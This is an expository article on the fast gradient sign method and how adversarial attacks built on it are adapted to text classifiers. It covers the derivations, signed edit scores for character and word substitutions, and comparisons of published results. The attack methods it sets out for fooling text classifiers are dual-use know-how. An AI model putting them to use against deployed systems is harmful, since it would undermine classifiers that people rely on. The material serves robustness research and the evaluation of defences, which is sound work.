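# The fast gradient sign method and its adaptation to text: sign and magnitude of the cost gradient for discrete inputs

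## How the fast gradient sign method changes an image

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an image so that a machine-learning model mislabels it. It makes each pixel brighter or darker by the same small amount, whichever increases the model's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as a way to produce such images with little computation, and as evidence for a theory of why they exist. Other researchers later adapted the method to text, which is difficult because a word can't be changed by a small amount as a pixel can. They have disagreed about which part of the FGSM calculation is still useful for text.

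The model under attack is a classifier, a program that assigns a label to a list of numbers. For a greyscale image, each number is the brightness of one pixel. A cost function, written J, measures the model's error on a given label, and training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to lower the cost. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the cost, using the cost gradient, which is the list of derivatives of the cost with respect to each input number. The sign of each derivative shows whether raising that number raises or lowers the cost, and the magnitude shows how much the cost changes per unit. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole gradient in roughly one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

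*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong output. Researchers normally set a perturbation budget, which limits how much the attacker may change the input. For images, the budget usually caps the change to each pixel at a small number ε (epsilon), on the assumption that changes this small don't alter the true label. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's parameters and gradients, while in a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. FGSM is a white-box attack, but an attacker can compute the altered image on one model and then try it on another whose parameters are secret.

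### Deriving the step

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, give the clearest derivation. Call the image x, its correct label y, the cost gradient g, and the attacker's change η. If the change is small, the model behaves almost as if it were linear around x, and the new cost is approximately

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

This is the first-order estimate. The budget requires every ηᵢ to lie between −ε and +ε. Since no term in the sum depends on any other, the attacker can maximise them one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε; where gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. Either way the term contributes ε times the magnitude of gᵢ. Collecting these choices gives FGSM:

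x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓJ is the cost gradient, and sign() replaces each component by +1, −1 or 0. A pixel with derivative 0.5 therefore moves as far as one with derivative 0.01, because the budget limits each pixel separately. The magnitudes still determine the first-order increase in cost, which is ε times their sum. According to *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018), the resulting cost differs from the highest attainable within the budget by order ε², so halving the step cuts the difference to about a quarter.

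FGSM can change a model's score a lot even when ε is tiny. Take a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its n inputs, and let m be the average magnitude of a weight. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, FGSM shifts the score by ε·m·n, and only n depends on the size of the image. Suppose ε is 0.01 and m is 0.1. On an image of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 inputs, the score moves by about 0.78. On a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, which has 268,203 inputs, it moves by about 268, although no input changes by more than 0.01. Randomly raising or lowering each input by 0.01 has much less effect because the contributions mostly cancel. If the weights all have magnitude 0.1, such a change to the small image typically shifts the score by about 0.03.

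FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear model that turns its score into a probability for one of two labels. For any ε, no other change of at most ε per pixel raises the cost more. The cost is log(1 + exp(−y·s)), where s is the score and y is +1 or −1. It rises as y·s falls, and because s is linear in the pixels, the sign step lowers y·s as far as possible. The first-order estimate of the new cost is still approximate, because the cost is not linear in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25.

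### How the budget decides between sign and magnitude

The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of the gradient because it limits the change to each pixel separately. A different limit gives a different step, and Shaham and colleagues work through the alternatives. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of squares), the best step is proportional to the gradient, magnitudes included, because a larger change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes, the best step puts the whole change into the pixel with the largest gradient magnitude. That pixel is also the best choice if only one pixel may change, by at most ε.

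A gradient with four components, (0.5, −0.2, 0.05, −0.01), shows the difference. With ε = 0.1:

| Budget | Best change | Estimated rise in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each input may move by at most 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.076 |
| The change may have Euclidean length at most 0.1 | (0.092, −0.037, 0.009, −0.002) | about 0.054 |
| One input may move, by at most 0.1 | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.05 |

The right-hand column can't be used to rank the methods, because their budgets allow steps of different lengths. The sign step in the top row has Euclidean length 0.2, twice the length allowed in the middle row. A step of length 0.2 along the gradient would have an estimated rise of 0.108, but it would move the first input by 0.185, which exceeds the per-input limit.

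In every row, the sign of the derivative determines whether an input is raised or lowered. If the largest component were −0.5, an attacker who could change only one input would lower that input by 0.1 and raise the cost by the same 0.05. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) writes the one-coordinate step this way, using the derivative's magnitude to choose the coordinate and its sign to choose the direction.

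One formula covers all three cases. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) measures the size of a change by its p-norm, (Σ|ηᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and finds that the best change to input i is proportional to

sign(gᵢ) · |gᵢ|^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The exponent determines how much the gradient's magnitude affects the change to each input under a given budget. A per-pixel limit corresponds to infinite p, which makes q equal to 1 and the exponent 0, so the magnitude has no effect. A limit on Euclidean length corresponds to p = 2 and an exponent of 1. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without bound and the change concentrates on the input with the largest gradient component. At p = 1, if several components tie for largest, any division of the budget among them is equally good. Text attacks usually limit the number of edited words, which resembles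 the p = 1 budget, though a word reaches the model as a one-hot vector or an embedding rather than a single number.

### What the first experiments found

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, a shallow softmax classifier (logistic regression extended to ten labels) misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, a multi-layer design of the time, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

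These networks date from 2014, and the changes to the images were not small. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the full range from black to white, and a person can see it. The justification for this setting is that each MNIST pixel is in effect either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digit. The CIFAR-10 figure applies to preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. The paper's evidence for invisible changes is a demonstration on GoogLeNet, a network for large photographs, where ε = 0.007 changed the label. That ε corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can store.

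Adding random noise of the same size to training images did little to protect a network against FGSM, as the linear argument predicts. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on a mixture of clean images and newly generated FGSM images, its error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel lowered the rate only to 86.2%.

### The linear explanation and its critics

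Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are nearly linear, a view now known as the linearity hypothesis. Popular network designs are deliberately close to linear because that makes them easy to train, and an ε·m·n attack exploits a nearly linear function of many inputs. Before 2014, the usual guess was that adversarial examples came from the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

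FGSM's success is limited evidence that linearity makes networks vulnerable. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" notes that a perturbation works if it has a positive dot product with the gradient and ε is large enough, which is a much weaker condition than linearity. Two other experiments in the paper provide more direct evidence. One used a radial basis function network, whose output is high only near certain stored points. It was wrong on 55.4% of FGSM images from MNIST, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. The other compared the mistakes of different models on images made to fool a maxout network. When both models were wrong, the linear softmax classifier chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the radial basis function network. That agreement would be hard to explain if deep networks did not behave at all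 linearly, though the paper does not claim that linearity explains every shared mistake.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity assumption directly. Many networks consist only of piecewise-linear operations, so any straight line through the space of images divides into segments on which the network is exactly linear. Their algorithm finds every segment boundary. They counted the segments per unit of distance between each test image and its FGSM version, then did the same for a random direction. If the assumption held strictly, the image and its FGSM version would lie on the same segment. They did not, and the FGSM lines tended to have more segments per unit of distance than the random ones. For normally trained networks on one of their two datasets, the median ratio was 1.36, with the middle half of cases between 0.99 and 1.76.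 Networks thus tend to be less linear along FGSM directions than along random ones, although about a quarter of the FGSM lines showed no such difference.

The number of breaks alone does not settle much, because the slope might barely change from one segment to the next. Sotoudeh and Thakur concede that the theory requires only a reasonably constant gradient, and they also measured how much the gradient changed. Averaged over the line, it differed from its starting value by more than 250%, which is strong evidence against a nearly linear cost surface between an image and its adversarial version. FGSM steps can still raise the cost on such a surface, and every image in the test had changed its label. The attack requires the cost to keep rising along one line, and the gradient can change considerably in other directions while that happens.

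Montanari and Wu (2022) prove in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* that, for a fully connected network with random weights, a short step along the gradient flips the sign of the output with a probability that approaches one as the number of inputs grows. Their proof shows that the network is approximately linear along the gradient, but not that it is linear in a whole neighbourhood of the image. The result concerns untrained networks and a step that keeps the magnitudes of the gradient's components, so it supports the general mechanism more than it supports FGSM on a trained classifier.

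Other critics doubt that the hypothesis explains adversarial examples, whatever the shape of the cost surface. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) reports that Tanay and Griffin found the hypothesis "unconvincing" and exhibited classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples at all. Such classes should not exist if linearity in many dimensions were sufficient. Tanay and Griffin argue instead that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between two labels is tilted and lies close to the region that real images occupy. The survey also reports support for the hypothesis from Krotov and Hopfield, who found that images made to fool models with weak, near-linear interactions did not fool models with higher-order ones. It concludes that the field had no agreed explanation. The strict form of the linear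 account looks untenable after Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements, but a looser form, in which the cost rises fairly steadily along the attacked direction, fits all the findings above.

### One step against many

If the gradient changes along the way, an attacker does better by computing it more than once. The basic iterative method takes a small sign step, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and steps again, clipping pixel values to stay within ε of the originals. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does nearly the same from a random starting point within ε of the original image. On large photographs, increasing the size of a single step appears to have little effect. Akhtar and Mian cite a result by Kurakin and colleagues in which FGSM's error rate on ImageNet stayed at around 63 to 69% for values of ε from 2 to 32.

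Iterated attacks have replaced FGSM as the serious test of a defence. Carlini and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, write that FGSM was meant to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks and "was never intended to be a strong attack". They accept it only as one component of an evaluation. Their main concern is gradient masking, in which training changes the cost surface near each image so that the local gradient no longer gives a useful direction for an attack. The model then resists FGSM even though adversarial examples still exist near the image. Training on FGSM images can cause this. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a survey, describes models that overfitted to FGSM in training and then failed against PGD, and reports that starting the FGSM step from a random point helps. The 17.9% error rate after adversarial training in 2014 was measured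 against FGSM alone, so it does not establish general robustness.

Carlini and colleagues also compare the two kinds of attack to check an evaluation. Iterated attacks should beat single-step ones, and if they do not, the evaluation probably has a fault. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) applied this check to its own models and found five-step PGD at least as successful as FGSM every time. FGSM remains in use because it takes so little compute. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) makes it the main gradient-based test in a larger security score, though it notes that PGD is substantially stronger.

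### Attacks on images that keep the magnitude

Iterating the method also makes it less clear that the magnitudes should be discarded. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) argues that taking the sign turns the step away from the direction in which the cost rises fastest. In the four-component example above, the angle between the gradient and its sign vector is about 45 degrees. The paper's simpler remedy multiplies the gradient by a constant, so that the step has the same length as the sign step but points along the true gradient, and then reduces any change above the per-pixel limit to that limit.

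When a single step uses the whole budget, the sign step already gives the largest first-order estimate of the rise in cost, so rescaling and trimming the gradient cannot improve on it. In the example, the rescaled and trimmed change is (0.1, −0.074, 0.018, −0.004), with an estimated rise of about 0.066, compared with 0.076 for the sign step. Rescaling and trimming can only have an advantage when the attacker takes many small steps. In the early steps, no pixel is near its limit, so the gradient direction raises the estimated cost more than the sign direction does for a step of the same length.

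Cheng and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs with ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale and ten steps. On the model used to compute the gradients, the plain iterated sign attack and their replacement both succeeded nearly 100% of the time, which left no room for improvement, but the replacement did better when they tried the finished images on other models. Images computed on the network Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 in 29.4% of cases with the sign and 41.9% with the rescaled gradient. The average gain over all the pairs of undefended models they tried was 9.8 percentage points. A second variant, which picks the scaling constant from the sorted magnitudes of the gradient, gained 18.7 points, but that figure is probably somewhat too high because they chose the variant's setting by looking at success against some of the same black-box models on which they then reported results. With attacks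 that accumulate gradients over successive steps, the simple rescaling brought no noticeable benefit, because most pixels hit the limit and the trimming removed the differences in magnitude.

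## What sign and magnitude tell an attacker when the input is text

A text classifier, like an image classifier, takes a list of numbers as input, but very few combinations of those numbers correspond to text. The attacker has to jump from one valid combination to another, and so uses the sign and magnitude of the gradient differently than for an image.

### How text becomes numbers

A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are characters in some models and words in others. One way to represent a token numerically is as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built a classifier that reads characters in this form. It uses an alphabet of 70 characters and reads up to 1,014 characters of a text, so each text enters the network as 70,980 numbers. Blanks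 and characters outside the alphabet become vectors of 70 zeros.

The other common form is the word embedding, a dense vector of real numbers that the model looks up in a table. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings. A typical word-level classifier of the same period used 300 numbers per word.

A small step from a one-hot vector doesn't produce another character. The letter c is (0, 0, 1, 0, …), and moving each component by 0.1 might give (0.1, −0.1, 0.9, 0.1, …). The network can compute an output for that vector, but the vector doesn't represent any character. To reach another character, the attacker must lower one component from 1 to 0 and raise another from 0 to 1.

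Embeddings look more like pixels because their components can take any real value. But words are isolated points in a 300-dimensional space, and a small step from one almost always ends at a point that matches no word. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) reports that image attacks produce invalid characters when applied to one-hot vectors, and produce vectors that match no word when applied to embeddings.

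### Applying FGSM directly to characters

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) give an example of what goes wrong when FGSM is applied to text in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*. They attacked the character-level classifier of Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, trained to sort short encyclopedia descriptions into 14 classes. The classifier correctly labelled a description beginning "The Suzuki DR-Z400 is a dual purpose motorcycle" as Means of Transportation. FGSM changed the label to Company, but it also changed the opening to "bgaaeaTheaSuzukicDR-Z400aisaaadualepurposecmotorcycle".

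Every letter of the original words survived, and only the blanks changed. Liang and colleagues don't explain why, but the encoding may be the reason. Suppose they turned the altered numbers back into text by taking the largest component at each position. A letter's component is still close to 1 after a small step, so the letter stays. At a blank, all 70 components start at 0 and end at +ε or −ε. Every character with a positive derivative then ties for largest, and a program that breaks ties by taking the first entry will output the earliest such character in the alphabet. If about half the derivatives are positive, about half the new letters should be a, and letters beyond the first few should be rare. This fits the printed text well, since ten of its 18 new letters are a and none comes later than g.

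On this reading, the letters are close to meaningless because FGSM discarded the magnitudes, the only information that could have distinguished a good letter from a poor one.

Liang and colleagues also tried changing only the few characters with the largest gradient magnitudes. The result is easier to read, but it contains "purboce", "matorcycle" and "maaufacturea", and they rejected it as unnatural. They used magnitude to choose which characters to replace, but the seven new letters are again all from the start of the alphabet (a, b, c and f), so magnitude probably played no part in choosing them. The example is therefore good evidence against applying FGSM directly to text, but weaker evidence against using the gradient to guide single-character edits. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient to choose both the character to replace and the new letter, and it changed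 a news classifier's label by altering one letter of "mood".

### The signed edit score

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues list measures that researchers use to limit an attack on text, including the number of changes, edit distance and the similarity of word vectors. An attacker who may change only three characters has to rank the possible edits to find the three that raise the cost most.

The first-order estimate supplies a ranking. Write g(t) for the derivative of the cost with respect to token t's component at a given position. Replacing the old token with a new one changes two components there: the old token's falls by 1 and the new token's rises by 1. Multiplying each change by its derivative and adding the results gives

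estimated change in cost = g(new) − g(old)

The signed edit score requires both the sign and the magnitude of each derivative. An attacker who kept only the signs could sort the replacements for a given character into those with a positive derivative and those with a negative one, but could not rank them within either group. With 70 characters to choose from, each group may contain dozens.

Setting the old token's vector to zeros lowers one component by 1, so the estimate is −g(old). Researchers often use this as the estimate for a deletion. In the classifier of Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, a blank is a vector of zeros, so −g(old) is the estimate for replacing a character with a blank, and g(new) is the estimate for replacing a blank with a character.

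Deleting a character also closes the gap it leaves, so Ebrahimi and colleagues treat a deletion as a chain of replacements. Removing the first letter of "ships" puts h in place of s, i in place of h, p in place of i, s in place of p, and padding in place of the final s. The estimate for the deletion is the sum of the estimates for these five replacements and can differ considerably from −g(old). Their model holds each word in its own block of positions, so the shifts stop at the end of the word. In a model that reads one continuous string, every character on one side of the gap moves.

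### A worked example

The example uses a model with three tokens, a, b and c, and a text with two positions, both holding a. In the last row of the table, we assume that a blank is a vector of zeros.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for (a, b, c) | (2.0, 1.8, 1.9) | (−0.4, 0.5, 0.1) |
| Length of the gradient | 3.29 | 0.65 |
| Score for a → b | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Score for a → c | −0.1 | +0.5 |
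| Score for a → blank | −2.0 | +0.4 |

An attacker who ranks positions by magnitude will choose position 1, whose gradient is about five times as long. Summing the absolute values or taking the largest component leads to the same choice. But every available edit at position 1 lowers the cost, which helps the classifier. The best edit in the text is a → b at position 2, with an estimated gain of 0.9.

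An attacker with only the signs sees (+, +, +) at position 1 and (−, +, +) at position 2. The attacker can pick out position 2, because the current token there has a negative derivative and both alternatives have positive ones, but can't tell that b has a larger gain (0.9) than c (0.5).

With ε = 0.1, the estimated rise in cost from FGSM is 0.67, of which 0.57 comes from position 1. The altered vectors are (1.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1, 0.1). The component for a is still the largest in both, so converting them back to tokens gives the original text.

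*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey by Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), describes the same loss of information in methods for explaining predictions. To show which words matter to a prediction, researchers often reduce the gradient at each position to its length, which gives each word a single number. Madsen and colleagues point out that this number can't distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that counts against it.

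### Why a large gradient can be irrelevant

The gradient at position 1 is long because its three components share a large common part. Subtract 1.9 from each and they become (0.1, −0.1, 0), with a length of only 0.14. The replacement scores stay exactly the same, because any constant k cancels:

(g(new) + k) − (g(old) + k) = g(new) − g(old)

Adding the same constant to every gradient component at a position can therefore make the gradient's magnitude there arbitrarily large without changing the score of any replacement. The constant describes how the cost would change if all the input components at that position rose together, but a replacement lowers one component by as much as it raises another.

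Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, found that this matters in practice for networks that read DNA, whose four letters also enter as one-hot vectors. The input components at each position of a real sequence always add up to 1, so training does not constrain the network's output for any other sum. Majdandzic and colleagues argue that the part of the gradient shared by all components at a position is therefore mostly noise, and they remove it by subtracting the mean at each position. In tests on synthetic sequences with planted patterns, the correction consistently brought the gradient maps closer to those patterns. The largest corrections came at positions where all the gradient components had the same sign, as at position 1 above.

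They also found that the common part was longer than the useful part at about 10 to 20% of positions, where the gradient made an angle of more than 45 degrees with the directions that a replacement can take. These figures come from DNA models with four letters, and the proportion in a text model could be quite different.

In the character model of Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, the common part partly reflects the difference between having some character in a place and having a blank. Blanks enter as zeros, so the input components add up to 1 at some positions and 0 at others, and the network learns from both cases. Adding a constant to every gradient component therefore changes −g(old), the estimate for blanking a character. At position 1, subtracting 1.9 from each component would change the score for blanking the a from −2.0 to −0.1.

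Subtracting the mean corrects the ranking in the worked example, since the length at position 2 is still 0.64. But magnitude still can't replace the signed score, because the length doesn't depend on which token is already there. If position 2 held b instead of a and had the same gradient, its length would still be 0.64, but both replacements there would lower the cost, by 0.9 and 0.4, and no replacement anywhere in the text would raise it.

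### When the length of the gradient is informative

Magnitude has a better justification for word embeddings. A word-level model looks up each word's embedding before it does anything else, so the attacker can take the gradient with respect to the embedding. Call this gradient h, and write e(w) for the embedding of word w. The one-hot derivative g(w) is the dot product of h and e(w), so the signed edit score becomes

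g(new) − g(old) = h · (e(new) − e(old))

A dot product equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1,

|g(new) − g(old)| ≤ ‖h‖ × ‖e(new) − e(old)‖

The estimated effect is thus at most the length of the gradient times the distance between the two words. If h has length 0.1 and every permitted replacement lies within a distance of 2, no replacement at that position can have an estimated effect above 0.2, and the attacker can skip the position. If h has length 3 instead, the estimated effect may be anything from −6 to +6, so the position is worth examining but may still have no useful replacement.

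Ranking the remaining positions by the length of h works better when the attacker has more replacements to choose from. If there were 10,000 candidate words, all equally far from the old one and in directions unrelated to h, the cosine for any one candidate in 300 dimensions would typically be around 0.06, positive or negative. The largest of the 10,000 cosines would be about 0.22 and would vary little from one position to the next, so the best score at each position would be roughly proportional to the length of h. With only three or four near-synonyms to choose from, as is usual for attackers who want to preserve a text's meaning, the best cosine would vary widely and would sometimes be negative. Real embeddings aren't scattered at random, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

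The common-part problem is also milder for embeddings. A change to h could add the same constant to every word's score only if all the embeddings lay on a single flat surface, and the embeddings of many thousands of words in 300 dimensions normally don't. Even so, the length can only help the attacker choose the position, and they still need the sign of the dot product to choose the word.

### How accurate the estimate is

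Liang and colleagues published enough numbers for one edit to compare the signed score with the actual result. Replacing "film" with the misspelling "flim" in a description of a film took the character-level classifier from 99.6% confidence in Film to 99.0% confidence in Company. The edit swaps two letters, so it consists of two replacements, and they list the derivatives for the cost on each label:

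| Replacement | Score, cost on Film | Score, cost on Company |
|---|---|---|
| i → l | 0.007 − (−0.019) = 0.026 | −1.72 − 4.62 = −6.33 |
| l → i | 0.015 − (−0.032) = 0.046 | −3.51 − 7.62 = −11.13 |
| Both | 0.073 | −17.46 |

The signs of the estimates all correctly predict the result, a higher cost on Film and a lower cost on Company. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues describe this attack, under the name TextFool, as using the gradient's magnitude instead of its sign. This fairly describes how the attack finds influential phrases, but Liang and colleagues used the signs to check this replacement.

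The estimated changes in cost are far from the actual ones. If the cost is the usual negative logarithm of the label's probability, the cost on Film rose from 0.004 to at least 4.6, more than sixty times the estimated rise, and the cost on Company probably fell by about 5.5, less than a third of the estimated fall. Both errors arise because the cost on a label is nearly flat when the classifier is almost certain of that label, which makes all the derivatives tiny, and steep when the label is very improbable. Within a single text, this affects every edit about equally and doesn't change their ranking. The effect differs between texts, so an attacker who compared raw magnitudes from a confident prediction and a doubtful one would mostly be measuring the classifier's confidence.

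The ranking can also be wrong because replacing a token is a long step. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the gradient already changes a great deal over an FGSM step on an image, and a replacement moves two components across their whole range. Madsen and colleagues note that an input can matter to the prediction even where its gradient is zero, since common network components have a flat region in which small changes have no effect. Scores for separate edits also leave out interactions. Two edits that each reverse a sentence's meaning may cancel when made together, which is not reflected in the sum of their scores.

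An attacker can avoid these errors by running the classifier on every possible edit and measuring the cost directly. For a text that fills all 1,014 positions of the character model, with 70 alternatives at each, choosing a single edit this way takes 70,980 forward passes. The signed score ranks the same edits after one forward and one backward pass, and the attacker can then run the classifier on the few that score highest.

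## Moving word vectors along the gradient and taking the nearest word

An attacker can use FGSM on text by applying the step to word embeddings and then replacing each altered vector with the embedding of a real word, usually the nearest one. This takes only one gradient calculation and a search by distance, and the attacker doesn't have to compile synonyms or choose edits by hand. Any image attack that alters a vector of real numbers can replace FGSM. The nearest word might also be a sensible substitute, since related words have similar embeddings.

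### Matching signs across a dictionary

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the signs to search for a real word directly. They attacked an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time, which they had trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. Its dictionary held 10,000 common words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers. The attack works as follows:

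1. Pick a word in the review.
2. Take the derivatives of the network's score for its current label with respect to the 128 numbers in that word's embedding, and keep only their signs.
3. For every word in the dictionary, subtract its embedding from the old word's embedding, and keep only the signs of the result.
4. Substitute the dictionary word whose signs agree with those of the derivatives in the most places.
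5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, pick another word.

Step 3 subtracts the new word's vector from the old word's because the attacker wants to lower the score for the current label. Where the derivative is positive, a matching sign means the new word's vector has a smaller value in that component, which should reduce the score.

Counting matching signs can favour the wrong word. Suppose the embeddings have three components and the derivatives are (0.9, −0.1, 0.1). A word that changes the embedding by (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) matches only one sign but raises the score by an estimated 0.07, to first order. A word that changes it by (−0.5, −0.1, 0.1) matches two signs but lowers the estimated score by 0.43. With 128 components, such errors partly average out. If all the components were independent and normally distributed, the word with the most matching signs would have, on average, about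 64% of the estimated effect of the best word in the dictionary. The signs alone are a usable guide, but they discard much of the information in the gradient.

Papernot and colleagues changed the network's label for all 2,000 training reviews, replacing an average of 9.18 words out of 71.06, or about 13%. The 100% error rate is weak evidence of the attack's strength, because the attack has no perturbation budget and stops only when the label changes. The number of replacements is more informative, but they don't compare it with the number needed when the replacements are random dictionary words. The network had also memorised the reviews under attack. It labelled all the training reviews correctly but only 78.21% of the test reviews, and they give no attack results for the test set.

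The algorithm does not check whether a replacement preserves meaning or grammar. In the published example, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" becomes "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". A person can still tell that the review is negative, but would notice the error. Replacing "terrible" with "excellent" could change a review's meaning. Papernot and colleagues left grammar to future work. According to the survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), the algorithm picks the words to replace at random, which makes grammatical errors very likely. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) attributes errors of syntax and meaning to the search for replacements, which is not restricted to similar words.

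### Moving every word and projecting back

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, stayed closer to the image attack. They moved the embeddings first and looked for real words afterwards. Two versions of the step are in use, where h is the cost gradient with respect to one word's embedding:

- the sign version adds ε · sign(h) to the embedding
- the proportional version adds ε · h

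In both, a nearest-neighbour search then replaces each altered vector with the closest embedding in the vocabulary. Researchers who add such steps during training to make a classifier more robust can skip the search, because nobody has to read the altered vectors.

Gong and colleagues also used DeepFool, an image attack that looks for the smallest change that will give an input a different label. They tested their framework on film reviews and two sets of Reuters news stories, and claimed to produce "very high-quality adversarial texts" that differed from the originals by only a few words. They withdrew the paper two days after posting it, saying that it lacked crucial details and that they would resubmit a full version. Their claim is therefore weak evidence, and the useful evidence about the method comes from other researchers who ran it.

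### How far a vector must move to become another word

Suppose the attacker moves the old word's embedding by η. For any candidate word, write Δ for its embedding minus the old word's. The squared distance from the altered vector to the candidate is ‖η‖² − 2η·Δ + ‖Δ‖². The first term is the same for every candidate, so the nearest word is the one with the largest value of

η · Δ − ½‖Δ‖²

The old word has Δ = 0 and scores 0, so the search returns it and the text doesn't change unless another word scores above 0. A candidate at distance d, whose direction has cosine c with the step, scores above 0 only if the step is longer than d/(2c). Since c can't exceed 1, any step shorter than half the distance to the closest other word has no effect.

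In 300 dimensions, the step usually has to be much longer. With 10,000 words scattered at random, a typical cosine was about 0.06 and the largest about 0.22. A near-synonym at distance 1 with a cosine of 0.06 needs a step longer than 8.3. An unrelated word three times as far away, with a cosine of 0.22, needs a step of only 6.8. As the step lengthens, the unrelated word therefore becomes the nearest word first, and the near-synonym never does. Lengthening the step further makes this worse, because η·Δ grows while ½‖Δ‖², the only term that favours nearby words, stays the same. Real embeddings form clusters, so some words will have a range of step lengths that produces a close substitute, but the range will differ between words.

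In the same formula, the proportional version gives η·Δ = ε(h·Δ), where h·Δ is the signed edit score. The search therefore picks the word with the best signed edit score after a penalty for distance. When ε is very large, it picks the word that the signed score alone would choose. The sign version replaces h·Δ with sign(h)·Δ, so the search no longer ranks words by their signed edit scores.

The versions also differ in which positions they change. The proportional step is short where the gradient is short, so words with little influence on the cost tend to stay the same. The sign step has the same length everywhere, about 17ε in 300 dimensions, so an ε large enough to change one word is likely to change many others. The proportional version should therefore change fewer words for the same effect on the classifier.

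### Sign and proportional steps compared

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) compared the two versions in *Elephant in the Room*, calling them FGM (sign) and FGVM (proportional). They attacked LSTMs and a convolutional network (CNN) on two sets of Yelp reviews, yelp50 and yelp200, with at most 50 and 200 tokens per review, and on rt, a set of single sentences from film reviews. They ran each attack for five steps and tuned its ε separately to bring the classifier's accuracy down to roughly the same level. They then measured how much of the original text remained, counting only the texts that fooled the classifier.

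The table shows results for the mildest attacks. BLEU measures overlap with the original wording and is 100 for an identical text. The fluency figure is the change in a score derived from a language model, and values nearer zero are better. In each pair, the sign version comes first.

| Data and classifier | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack | BLEU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yelp50, LSTM with attention | 96.8 | 93.0 / 93.4 | 34.6 / 29.1 | −25.9 / −17.7 |
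| yelp50, CNN | 94.3 | 92.3 / 93.4 | 65.9 / 89.0 | −16.6 / −5.8 |
| yelp200, LSTM with attention | 97.9 | 92.1 / 94.2 | 13.8 / 55.4 | −37.8 / −18.3 |
| rt, LSTM with attention | 78.8 | 66.3 / 66.3 | 4.9 / 25.3 | −29.1 / −24.4 |

The proportional version preserved more of the wording in three of the four cases. The fairest comparison is on rt, where both attacks reduced accuracy to 66.3% and the proportional version's BLEU was five times as high. On yelp200 and against the CNN, the proportional version was also the weaker attack, which probably explains part of its advantage. Against the CNN, it lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the sign version.

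Neither version was consistently better in stronger attacks on the yelp50 LSTM. At the next level, the sign version had a BLEU of 15.4 with accuracy at 88.7%, and the proportional version had a BLEU of 7.6 with accuracy at 83.9%. At the strongest level, the sign version had a BLEU of 2.7 with accuracy at 72.7%, and the proportional version had 4.6 with accuracy at 77.8%. At both levels, the version that reduced accuracy more also damaged the text more, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of the sign from the effect of a larger step.

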